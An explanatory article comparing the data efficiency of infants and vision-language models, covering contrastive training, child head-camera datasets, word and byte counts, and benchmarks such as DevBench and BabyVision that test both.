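# The data efficiency gap between infants and vision-language models

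## What is being compared when infants are set beside vision-language models?

The data efficiency gap is the difference between how much experience a young child needs to recognise things and understand their names, and how much data a vision-language model needs to do the same. A vision-language model is a neural network trained to relate images or video to text, and data efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of data. Developmental psychologists study the gap to find out how children learn from so little data, and AI researchers study it because they want models that need less.

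A toddler learning the word "ball" sees the same few balls again and again, sometimes partly hidden and sometimes so close that they fill her view. She hears the word in ordinary talk, sometimes while holding the ball and sometimes when nobody can find it. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, ran an object detector over 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by children. They found that a few kinds of object dominated the view, often at unusual angles, in clutter or partly hidden. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) followed eight categories, including cups and chairs, through infants' mealtimes. On average, the three individual objects an infant saw most often in a category made up 78% of her views of that category.

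A vision-language model learns the word "ball" from captioned web images, such as a shop's photograph of a beach ball or a news picture of a football. Its training data contains hundreds of millions to billions of image-caption pairs. Children and models can then take similar tests. Psychologists say a word and watch which picture the child looks at. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, adapted this procedure for models by giving them a word, such as "ball", and four images. The model must pick the matching image, so guessing scores 25%.

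Infants and vision-language models both need grounding, the connection between words and the things, properties and events they refer to. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the word "cat". A child must work out that the word refers to one particular cat and to other cats, but not to dogs or horses. This is hard because any amount of evidence about how people use a word fits an endless range of meanings.

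### Matching images with texts

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. When an image embedding and a text embedding have the same number of entries, a program can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP on this comparison. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and the team at OpenAI trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs from the internet. Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which N are real and the rest are mismatches. Contrastive training adjusts the two encoders so that the similarity of real pairs goes up and that of mismatched pairs goes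 down. For image *i* the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the image, $u_i$ that of its own text, and $u_j$ runs over every text in the batch. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the products are cosine similarities. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count: the lower it is, the more they matter. A second loss runs the other way, from each text to all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07 and changed during training. Vong and Lake kept it fixed at 0.07 when they applied the same loss to video frames and the speech recorded with them.

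Suppose a frame from a child's camera shows a ball, the batch holds three utterances, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Utterance | Similarity to the frame | Divided by 0.1 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Throw me the ball" | 0.30 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| "Do you want banana?" | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| "Grandma rang this morning" | 0.10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

If the parent said the first of these, the correct text gets a probability of about 0.67 and the loss is about 0.41. If the parent instead talked about Grandma while the ball lay in plain view, the recording pairs the frame with the third utterance, and the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.41. Giving all three texts equal probability would produce a loss of only 1.10. The model does worse than that because it correctly rates the frame as most similar to the text about the ball.

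The next training step strengthens the false link. The loss changes with each text's similarity to the ball at the rate (p − y)/τ, where p is the text's probability and y is 1 for the paired text and 0 for the others. This rate is −9.1 for the Grandma utterance, so training raises its similarity, and +6.7 for "Throw me the ball", so training lowers its similarity. If the pairing had been true, the rate for the correct text would have been −3.3, about a third the size of the rate for the false link.

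Alignment here, unlike in AI safety, means how well the words at a given moment describe what is in view at that moment. A single misaligned pair does little harm, because talk about Grandma accompanies many different scenes and its effects on the model largely cancel, while "ball" is repeatedly heard when a ball is in view. The harm grows with the proportion of misaligned pairs. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reassigned a growing share of the captions in a set of photographs, and a contrastive model's accuracy fell at every step, reaching chance once all the captions were shuffled. Such mismatches also occur naturally in homes. In one child's recordings, Vong and Lake found many stretches in which the parents were discussing something unrelated to the scene, and models trained on her data did worse than models trained on two other children's.

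### Producing the caption

The CLIP team first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contains and ignored their order. Training the model to match images with captions instead made learning about four times faster again. Radford and colleagues attributed the difficulty of predicting exact words to the wide variety of text that accompanies images. Changing the objective while keeping the same kind of data thus altered the speed of learning roughly twelvefold, so a gap between infants and models measured with one training method may not hold for another.

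Word-by-word prediction works better when a language model already knows how to put a sentence together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model already trained on text, and called the result LLaVA. A learned matrix converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind Vicuna uses for words, so that the picture enters the prompt like a run of extra words. (Later versions use a small neural network in place of the matrix, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes.) The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the loss adds up how improbable it found each correct token:

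$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The team first trained only the matrix, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

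LLaVA's three quarters of a million training examples are only part of the data it depends on. Any count must also include the 400 million image-text pairs used to train its frozen CLIP encoder and the text used to train its language model, Vicuna. Lin and colleagues avoided inherited training data in their comparisons by training the image encoder and the language model from scratch for each corpus they tested.

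Misaligned speech causes a different problem in this recipe. If the words have little to do with the image, a model can lower its loss by predicting each word from the words before it, without using the image. It may then become more fluent without any grounding.

### Learning to see without words

A model can also learn vision before language. It can do this through self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the raw data rather than from human labels. One common method, DINO, trains a network to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. V-JEPA hides parts of a video and trains a network to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. Neither method needs captions, and the resulting encoder can later be used in a vision-language model. Vong and Lake trained a separate image encoder on each child's video, froze nearly all of it, and then added the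 speech. Such training often repeats the same footage, while a child lives through each hour once, which complicates any count in hours. The V-JEPA model in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) trained on about 1,500 hours of short clips drawn from a corpus of about 868 hours.

### The recordings

Most of the child data in this field comes from two collections of egocentric video, meaning video from the learner's point of view. For the older one, SAYCam, three children wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly 6 and 32 months. The recordings total around 500 hours, though papers count them slightly differently. The families lived in Australia and the United States and spoke only English. None of the children had a sibling during the recordings, and all three mothers were psychologists. Sam, the child whose recordings researchers have used most, was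 diagnosed with autism at age three, after recording had ended. Vong and Lake point to earlier research that found limited differences in how caregivers speak to autistic and other toddlers.

BabyView is larger and has sharper video. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, mounted a GoPro camera on a child's safety helmet, turned to capture both an adult's face and the objects in the child's hands. Their first release, 2025.1, holds 868 hours from 31 families with children between five months and three years old. Other sources give slightly different counts for this release: Lin and colleagues report 863 hours, the BabyView project's *Dataset* page lists 894, and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports 34 children. A second release brings the total to 1,428 hours. The project is aiming for 4,000, which it estimates is equivalent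 to one year of a child's life.

These homes are a little more varied than SAYCam's but still far from typical. In 24 of the 31 families, at least one parent has a graduate degree. Seven of the families are those of researchers in cognitive development, and the families who reported their income averaged about $232,000. Fourteen of the children hear more than one language at home. It is not known whether the corpora contain more explanatory talk than most children hear, and a model's success on them might not carry over to other households.

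The cameras miss much of a child's experience. Parents choose when to record and can delete footage afterwards, and BabyView includes no bathtime. SAYCam's two hours of recording a week cover under 3% of a child's waking time, based on the project's figure of 4,000 waking hours a year. The recordings don't directly capture touch, taste or the child's intentions. Models usually receive speech as automatic transcripts, and in a hand-checked sample of BabyView, these had about 35 word errors for every 100 words spoken.

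Head cameras also record what is in front of a child's face, though the child may be looking at only part of it. For toddlers handling objects, the error is moderate. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. The error matters more for word learning. According to eye-tracking work described in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, infants who hear an object's name during toy play tend to focus on one object and ignore the others in view, while a model trained on the whole frame has to sort through all of them. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* suggests how much gaze data could help. Its models trained on video cropped around where toddlers were looking, and one 12-minute play session was enough for them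 to recognise individual objects from different viewpoints. Models trained on the adults' views did significantly worse.

### How many examples, and of what kind

"Children learn from less data" can mean that a child needs fewer examples than a model when the examples are equally good. It can also mean that a child can learn from examples that are almost useless to a model, such as seeing a ball half hidden under the sofa while somebody talks about lunch. A toddler differs from CLIP in both respects, so comparing them directly doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

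Long and colleagues used the same self-supervised method, DINOv2, to train networks on different image collections, then froze each network and fitted a simple classifier on top to sort ImageNet photographs. Training on ImageNet's 1.4 million pictures gave 77.6% accuracy, while training on about 8 million frames from 430 hours of BabyView gave 52.2%. This comparison favours ImageNet because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the BabyView frames amount to far fewer than 8 million separate examples, and because the test uses the same sort of photograph as the ImageNet training. Yet the ImageNet network also did better at judging depth and at marking out the regions of a scene in other photographs. When the team added over 400 more hours of BabyView to a mixture of BabyView and SAYCam, accuracy on the ImageNet test stayed at 53.3%.

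Lin and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind for models that learn from words and images together. They trained a contrastive model and a caption-generating model on each of four corpora of roughly equal size. Both models performed close to chance when trained on BabyView and clearly better when trained on captioned photographs. That difference comes from the kind of data. The most likely explanation is weak alignment between what infants see and what they hear, since *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found little alignment in BabyView homes.

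Researchers sometimes change the kind of data a model receives before training, which makes comparisons of raw hours misleading. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used an existing video-text model to score how well the speech in SAYCam clips matched the picture, and kept only the clips that scored well enough. This left 138 of 478 hours for its paired training set. A child's experience isn't filtered this way, and the filter also depends on the data used to train the video-text model.

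The kind of data also includes its variety, which can differ between datasets with the same number of hours. *Zero-shot World Models* trains one model on 132 hours from a single child and another on 132 hours drawn at random from all 34 children in its corpus. The second dataset includes more homes, rooms and balls.

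## How much data does each learner receive?

A large language model's training data contains roughly a million times as many words as a toddler hears, but the toddler receives slightly more data when both are measured in bytes. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, and other units give ratios in between.

### Words

The fullest count of the speech around individual children comes from a Princeton University project described in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. The recordings total about 1.18 million hours, counting each device separately. Fifteen homes at about 11.9 hours a day for 944 days make roughly 169,000 hours of family life, so on average about seven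 devices were running at once.

The infant was also often away from the recording devices. In each of the eight homes whose data the team has fully processed, at least one device ran for 4,769 to 12,307 hours. Software detected the infant in 1,795 to 7,239 of those hours, and both the infant and speech in 1,460 to 6,169. It searched for the infant only in minutes that contained speech, so these figures largely omit quiet play.

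*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of roughly 6 to 27 million words per child from the same eight homes. No child had more than 990 days of recordings, so the most talkative home averaged at least 27,000 words a day. That home's transcripts contain nearly as many words as the English part of CHILDES, a shared archive of transcripts of children's conversations, which holds about 29 million words according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026).

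These totals could be too high or too low. They leave out anything the child heard on outings or in rooms without a microphone, but they include everything people said in the room where the child probably was, even a parent's phone calls. The automatic transcripts differed from a human's by about 51 words in every 100, though two humans transcribing the same audio differed by 49. The software and the humans largely agreed on which minutes contained more words (a correlation of 0.84), so the totals are more reliable than the individual words.

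Children in other families may hear much less. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, used a million words a month as a soft upper bound and 100,000 for homes with little speech, which add up to 60 million and 6 million words by age five. The most talkative of the eight Princeton homes had at least 830,000 words a month, close to or above Frank's upper bound, and the quietest had at least 180,000, so the eight homes probably don't include the children who hear least. At the other extreme, *AI Learning Efficiency* describes a hypothetical child who hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day. That child would hear 105 million words in four years, which is unlikely in any real home.

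Frank set his estimates against GPT-3, which had 500 billion tokens of training text, and Chinchilla, which had about a trillion. He concluded that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children, and at least three more than even the best-read adults. Models have grown since then. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) gives 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, as typical for a large language model. Against the eight Princeton homes, that makes

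$$\frac{20\text{ trillion words}}{27\text{ million words}} \approx 740{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20\text{ trillion words}}{6\text{ million words}} \approx 3.3\text{ million}$$

Feng and colleagues use rounder numbers, 10 to 100 million words for children in early development and 1 to 10 trillion for models. The ratio is therefore between 10,000 and a million. Frank's range is dated because models' training datasets have since grown.

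Writers often express the same gap in years, which requires an assumption about how fast a person takes in words. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a human learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. LeCun calculates that someone reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read 20 trillion words. A child hearing a million words a month would need about 1.7 million years to hear that many.

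The trillions of words apply to vision-language models that contain a pretrained language model, as LLaVA does. CLIP learned language from captions alone. If its captions average ten words, which is a reasonable guess, its 400 million pairs contain 4 billion words, 150 to 670 times as many as the Princeton microphones recorded around one child. The gap in words between model and child is therefore thousands of times smaller for CLIP than for a model built on a large language model.

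A spoken word may also carry more information than a printed one. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that speech and sign come with prosody (the rhythm and melody of an utterance), gesture and knowledge of the world, which text doesn't straightforwardly encode. "Hot!" shouted across a kitchen counts as one word, even though the tone and setting add information. Word ratios therefore probably overstate the model's advantage, though nobody has measured by how much.

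### Looks and pictures

For vision, the closest thing a child has to a separate picture is a fixation, the moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models*, estimate that children make around 90 million fixations by age two, based on a rate of about 1.4 a second. That estimate leaves no time for sleep. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 1.4 times 63 million is 88 million. With 11 waking hours a day, the total is closer to 40 million:

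$$1.4 \times 3{,}600 \times 11 \times 730 \approx 40\text{ million}$$

CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, ten times the child's 40 million. Zhu and colleagues note that the larger image datasets contain billions. Each billion is 25 times the child's total. The child's total also includes blank walls and repeated looks at the same spoon, while the builders of web datasets filter their pictures.

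In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) instead assume that a baby sees one new object every ten seconds for ten waking hours a day, which makes 3,600 objects a day and about 2.6 million by age two. "New" can hardly mean never seen before, because an infant sees few different objects in a day. By this count, CLIP receives about 150 times as many examples as the child. The two estimates cover the same two years, but their ratios differ by a factor of fifteen.

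CLIP's images come with text, so a fairer comparison might count the utterances a child hears while looking at something. If an utterance averages five words, the 6 to 27 million words from the Princeton homes make 1.2 to 5.4 million utterances. CLIP has 74 to 330 times as many pairs. The child must get fewer useful pairs than utterances, because speech is only weakly aligned with what the child sees.

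Measured in hours, models trained on children's own video receive less data than children do. At the BabyView project's figure of 4,000 waking hours a year, a two-year-old has been awake for about 8,000 hours. A model trained on the 868 hours of the first BabyView release gets about a ninth of that. When such a model does worse than a toddler, it may be partly because it has seen less of this kind of data. Video in general is plentiful. LeCun estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes, which equals a child's waking hours up to age four.

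### Bytes

LeCun has argued for years that young children receive more data than language models do, because they get it through their eyes. LeCun (2024) assumed that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, and that two million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

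Yann LeCun estimated a language model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his figures, a child receives more than 50 times as much data. From this he concludes, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world rather than from language.

LeCun's 2026 slides still put the child ahead, but only by a factor of about 1.3. He now allows each nerve fibre 1 byte a second, which cuts the child's total to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, while the text has grown to 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Most of the change in the child's lead comes from the assumption about nerve fibres, and another modest revision could erase what remains. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes the two amounts as about the same, which fits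 the current figures better than its headline does.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence (2023)* calculates how much information each waking second would have to contain for a three-year-old to match a language model. For Llama, a Meta model trained on 22.4 trillion bits of data, the required rate was about 474,000 bits a second. Using LeCun's 2026 figure for text raises it to about 15 million. LeCun's two million fibres, each carrying 1 byte a second, supply 16 million.

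The main objection to all these calculations is that successive views are highly redundant. At 2 million bytes a second, a baby who lies on her back and looks at the ceiling for ten seconds takes in 20 million bytes, as much as 4.4 million words of text. In 15 seconds, she takes in more data than everything the Princeton team transcribed in the quietest home. Text is redundant too, so a fair comparison would compress both, but text would shrink far less than the view of a still ceiling, which would shrink to almost nothing.

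LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy, according to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). A network can predict the hidden part of a video only if the visible part constrains it, so it could learn nothing from pure noise, which has no redundancy. Redundancy does make a stream learnable, but it also means that the thousandth view of the same kitchen adds much less than the first, even though a count of bytes gives both the same weight. These diminishing returns may be why extra hours of BabyView didn't help Long and colleagues' network.

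Bytes also differ in what a learner can learn from them. A child may well learn from vision that unsupported cups fall, and LeCun's argument is strongest for that sort of knowledge. But the child can't learn that the object is called a cup from visual input alone, however much of it there is.

The comparison with text leaves out the pictures that vision-language models also receive. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Zhu and colleagues used, takes up 150,528 bytes before compression. At that size, CLIP's 400 million pictures total 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about half of LeCun's current estimate for a child by age four. Around 770 million pictures would match his estimate, and the largest datasets contain far more. The comparison is rough, because the retina has already compressed the data that the optic nerve carries. So even when data is measured in bytes, as LeCun measures it,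 a four-year-old has not clearly received more than a large vision-language model.

The table compares the counts. The ages differ between rows, each item counts once, and no row includes whatever evolution supplied before birth.

| Unit | Child | Model | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, against a language model | 6–27 million in up to 990 recorded days | 20 trillion | Model, by 740,000 to 3.3 million times |
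| Words, against CLIP's captions | 6–27 million in up to 990 recorded days | about 4 billion, at ten words a caption | Model, by 150 to 670 times |
| Image-text pairs | 1.2–5.4 million utterances, at five words each | 400 million (CLIP) | Model, by 74 to 330 times |
| Fixations or pictures | 40 million by age 2 | 400 million (CLIP) | Model, by 10 times |
| Hours of a child's view | 8,000 by age 2 | 868 (BabyView, first release) | Child, by 9 times |
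| Bytes, against text | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ by age 4 | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ | Child, by 1.3 times |
| Bytes, against CLIP's pictures | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ by age 4 | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ | Child, by 1.9 times |

### Repetition

Image models usually train on the same dataset many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million different image-text pairs for 32 epochs, so it processed 12.8 billion pairs in total. If each of a child's fixations counts as one picture, CLIP received 10 times as many pictures as the child when repeats are excluded, and 320 times as many when they are included.

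Zhu and colleagues tested how much extra passes over the same pictures help. They moved a simulated viewer through a furnished virtual house, trained a self-supervised network on the pictures it collected, and measured how accurately the network's embeddings could be used to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 9.5% with about 14,000 pictures and 17.4% with about 100,000 different pictures of the same house. When the network made more passes over the 14,000 pictures, enough to match the total training of the larger run, accuracy was 12.4%. New views of the same rooms therefore helped more than repetition did. A second training method, which treated pictures taken from nearby positions as similar, gave the same order. The accuracies are all low, and a virtual house is much tidier than a real one, so the order of the results matters more than their sizes.

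Children have no obvious equivalent of an epoch, a full pass through the training data. Raviv and colleagues compare standard training to a child reliving her first three years over and over, each time in a random order. They trained their speech model on the Princeton recordings in a way closer to how memory works. At the end of each simulated day, the model trained again on a limited sample of speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be sampled. They based this on evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep. Nobody knows how many times a toddler's brain replays each fixation, so the number of examples a child processes is unknown. To match CLIP's 12.8 billion, the brain would have to replay every fixation about 320 times.

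Much of a child's repetition happens while she is awake, and it is more varied than CLIP's. CLIP trains on the same photograph 32 times, while a toddler sees the same cup at every breakfast in different light, from a different side, and sometimes with milk in it. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that varied repetition is better than exact repetition, but a count of distinct objects would not measure this variation.

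## What do young children know at each age, and are models tested on the same things?

To compare how efficiently children and models learn, researchers have to measure what each has learned as well as how much data each received. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers infer what they know from brain scans, where they look and what their parents report.

### Visual categories at two months

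In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 two-month-olds with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The infants were awake and watched pictures that grew larger to hold their attention. The pictures covered 12 categories of things infants commonly see in life or in books, with three examples of each. The team also scanned 65 infants at nine months. After discarding scans with too much head movement, the team compared data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months with data from 17 adults.

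For each pair of pictures, the team measured how similar the brain's responses were. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise objects, two pictures from the same category produced more similar responses than two from different categories, even at two months. This was still true after the team controlled for the objects' size, colour, elongation and compactness. The responses also separated animate from inanimate things, although responses to a rubber duck grouped with those to animate things at every age. The correlation between the measured similarities and a perfect animate-inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In behavioural studies, infants don't show this distinction until about 10 months.

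These figures describe groups of infants, and the team corrected them for noise. The uncorrected signal was tiny, with average correlations between responses to different pictures in this region ranging from −0.008 to 0.008 at two months. The scans can't show whether any particular two-month-old could use a category to do anything. They also don't show that the categories are innate, since a two-month-old has had hundreds of waking hours in which to learn, and a neural network that learned from images formed similar groupings.

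### Understanding words from six months

The main test of early word comprehension is looking-while-listening. *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures* explains that the test relies on people's tendency to look at things as they hear them named. For example, a child sees a ball and a shoe side by side, and a voice asks her to look at the ball. Her accuracy is the share of her looking time spent on the ball during the next few seconds. If she is looking at the shoe when the word begins, the time she takes to switch to the ball shows how quickly she recognised the word.

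For decades, researchers believed that infants understood their first words at about eight months, according to *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants*. In 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported that infants aged six to nine months looked towards pictures of common things, such as foods, when they heard the names. Later studies have found this early comprehension to be fragile. *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations* (Steil, Friedrich and Schild, 2021) tested 42 infants between 6 and 14 months old from German-speaking homes, using an unfamiliar man's voice. Overall, the infants looked no more at the named picture than at the other one. They did better when one of the two words was more common than the other, and the Norwegian infants showed word knowledge only with such pairs. An infant could pass such a trial by matching a familiar-sounding word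 to a familiar-looking thing, without knowing exactly what the word means.

Even when infants succeed, the effect on their looking is small. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, hearing a picture's name multiplied the odds of looking at it by 1.28. An infant who had been dividing her time equally between two pictures would spend about 56% of it on the named one. The effect was larger in older infants.

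Comprehension then improves gradually. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 datasets from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to five years. Older children recognised words faster, more accurately and more consistently from trial to trial. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of age, so children gained about as much between one and two years as between two and four. There is therefore no single age at which a child comes to "know" a word, and a comparison with a model has to specify both an age and a level of accuracy.

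These experiments mostly use words that children of the tested age are likely to know already, so high accuracy is weak evidence of a large vocabulary. To measure vocabulary size, researchers usually ask parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory is a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. The form for children up to 18 months can cover both, while the form for 16 to 30 months covers only words the child says. According to *Gazing Into Language Development*, the checklist gives consistent results when parents repeat it, but it may miss differences between infants who don't yet speak. For example, when a child fetches a ball on request, a parent can't easily tell whether the child understood the word or followed a pointing finger.

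Frank and colleagues had checklists for 14 of their 26 datasets. Children who recognised words faster also tended to add vocabulary faster. This may be because a child who quickly recognises "ball" in "put the ball in the crate" has more time to work out what "crate" means.

### DevBench and patterns of error

*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests vision-language models on seven tasks with human data, mostly from children. One is looking-while-listening, with data from 294 children aged about 18 to 30 months. In another, 1,780 children and adults aged three and over heard a word and chose among four pictures. In a grammar test, 11- and 12-year-olds had to find, for example, the picture of a brown horse chasing a white dog when another picture showed a brown dog chasing a white horse.

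The benchmark measures whether a model spreads its choices across the pictures as people do. Suppose 70% of children choose the lollipop when they hear "lollipop", 20% choose the candy, 5% the doorbell and 5% the crumb. One model gives the lollipop a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. A second also gives the lollipop 70%, but gives the crumb 20% and the candy only 5%. The two models are equally accurate, but the first errs more like a child. Tan and colleagues captured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over *T* trials:

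$$D = \min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} h_{ti}\log\frac{h_{ti}}{m_{ti}}, \qquad m_{ti} = \frac{e^{\beta s_{ti}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{tj}}}$$

Here $h_{ti}$ is the share of people's choices (or looking time) that goes to picture *i* on trial *t*, and $s_{ti}$ is the model's score for how well that picture matches the words. β sets how strongly the model's choices favor higher-scoring pictures, and the researchers pick the value that brings those choices closest to people's. Identical patterns give a divergence of 0. With the probabilities above, the first model's divergence is 0.07 and the second's is 0.21.

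The table gives the divergences for three models. ViLT and CLIP learned from captioned images, while CVCL learned from a child's head-camera recordings. The human column gives the divergence between two halves of the participants, and the last column is for an untrained network.

| Task | Humans | ViLT (4.1 million images) | CLIP-large (400 million) | CVCL (600,000) | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
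| Looking-while-listening | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| Word to one of four pictures | 0.091 | 0.326 | 0.179 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Grammar | 0.028 | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.911 | 0.908 |

Models trained on captioned images match toddlers almost perfectly on the two-picture test, but none comes close to 11- and 12-year-olds on grammar. Less accurate models resembled younger children, while more accurate ones resembled older children and adults. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed the same progression on the four-picture task as it was trained.

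CVCL beat the other trained models on a task that compares how infants and models group pictures. Its similarity to infants aged 4 to 14 months was 0.138, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. But the untrained network scored 0.246, nearly the same as the human figure of 0.251, and the task used data from only 73 infants. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what any model learned, including whether CVCL benefited from its child's-eye recordings.

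The grammar results are also old. Tan and colleagues tested models that give each picture a matching score. Most newer models generate text instead, and there was no agreed way to get comparable scores from them, so the results don't show that grammar is hard for current models.

### Tests for toddlers, adapted for models

The NIH Baby Toolbox, released in February 2025, is a set of standard tests for children up to 42 months old. *BabyVLM-V2* turned the toolbox's vision-related tests into ten tasks for models, including counting, remembering which animals have appeared before and finding an object that matches another's orientation. It replaced most of the cartoon drawings with images from SAYCam and replaced eye tracking with multiple choice. It also trained a "baby model" from scratch on SAYCam.

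| Learner | Overall | Picture vocabulary | Left/right matching | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 93.0% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% | 93.8% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Baby model | 63.9% | 32.4% | 96.4% | 47.3% |
| Guessing | 31.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

The baby model does as well as GPT-5 at left/right matching but barely better than guessing at vocabulary. Its successes owe much to practice, because after the initial training the researchers gave it thousands of worked examples of most of the tasks, including 12,300 for left/right matching. It scored close to chance on two tasks it hadn't practiced, one of them looking-while-listening. The vocabulary result is more informative, because the model still didn't learn many words from 22,400 practice examples.

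The table has no scores for children. The team is collecting them and expects this to take a couple of years. Until then, nobody knows whether a typical two-year-old would score about 63.9% or much higher. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, dates from 2025, so newer models may already be better at counting.

### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions written to need as little language and knowledge as possible. A model has to trace a line through a tangle, match an object to its shadow, count stacked blocks or imagine folded paper. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and the 16 adults who took the whole test averaged 94.1%.

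Despite the benchmark's name, no babies took part. Chen and colleagues gave a 20-question version to 80 children from a single school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. The questions therefore take some effort at age three and test skills that are still developing at school age.

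The best models have since nearly caught up with adults. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), which develops the K3 model, published BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 85.7% for K3. These models could run Python code while answering, for instance to enlarge part of a picture, which makes the comparison with January uneven. But the tool is unlikely to explain the full 41-point rise, since it added only about 2 to 23 points on other picture tests in the same table. BabyVision no longer supports the claim that leading models lack basic visual skills. Its scores also reveal little about how efficiently models acquired those skills, because they don't reflect how much data each model trained on.

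### Unfairness in both directions

A low score on a children's test is weaker evidence of ignorance in an infant than in a model. Infants can get bored, look at a parent or cry, and one who understands a word may still look at the other picture because it is more interesting. Infants' scores also depend more on luck. The sessions in Frank and colleagues' data yielded an average of only 15 usable trials, of which five or six gave a reaction time. If each trial were a coin toss, a child who knew nothing would still get at least 10 of the 15 right 15% of the time. The picture vocabulary test in *BabyVLM-V2* has about 1,100 questions, so luck typically changes a model's score by only about one percentage point.

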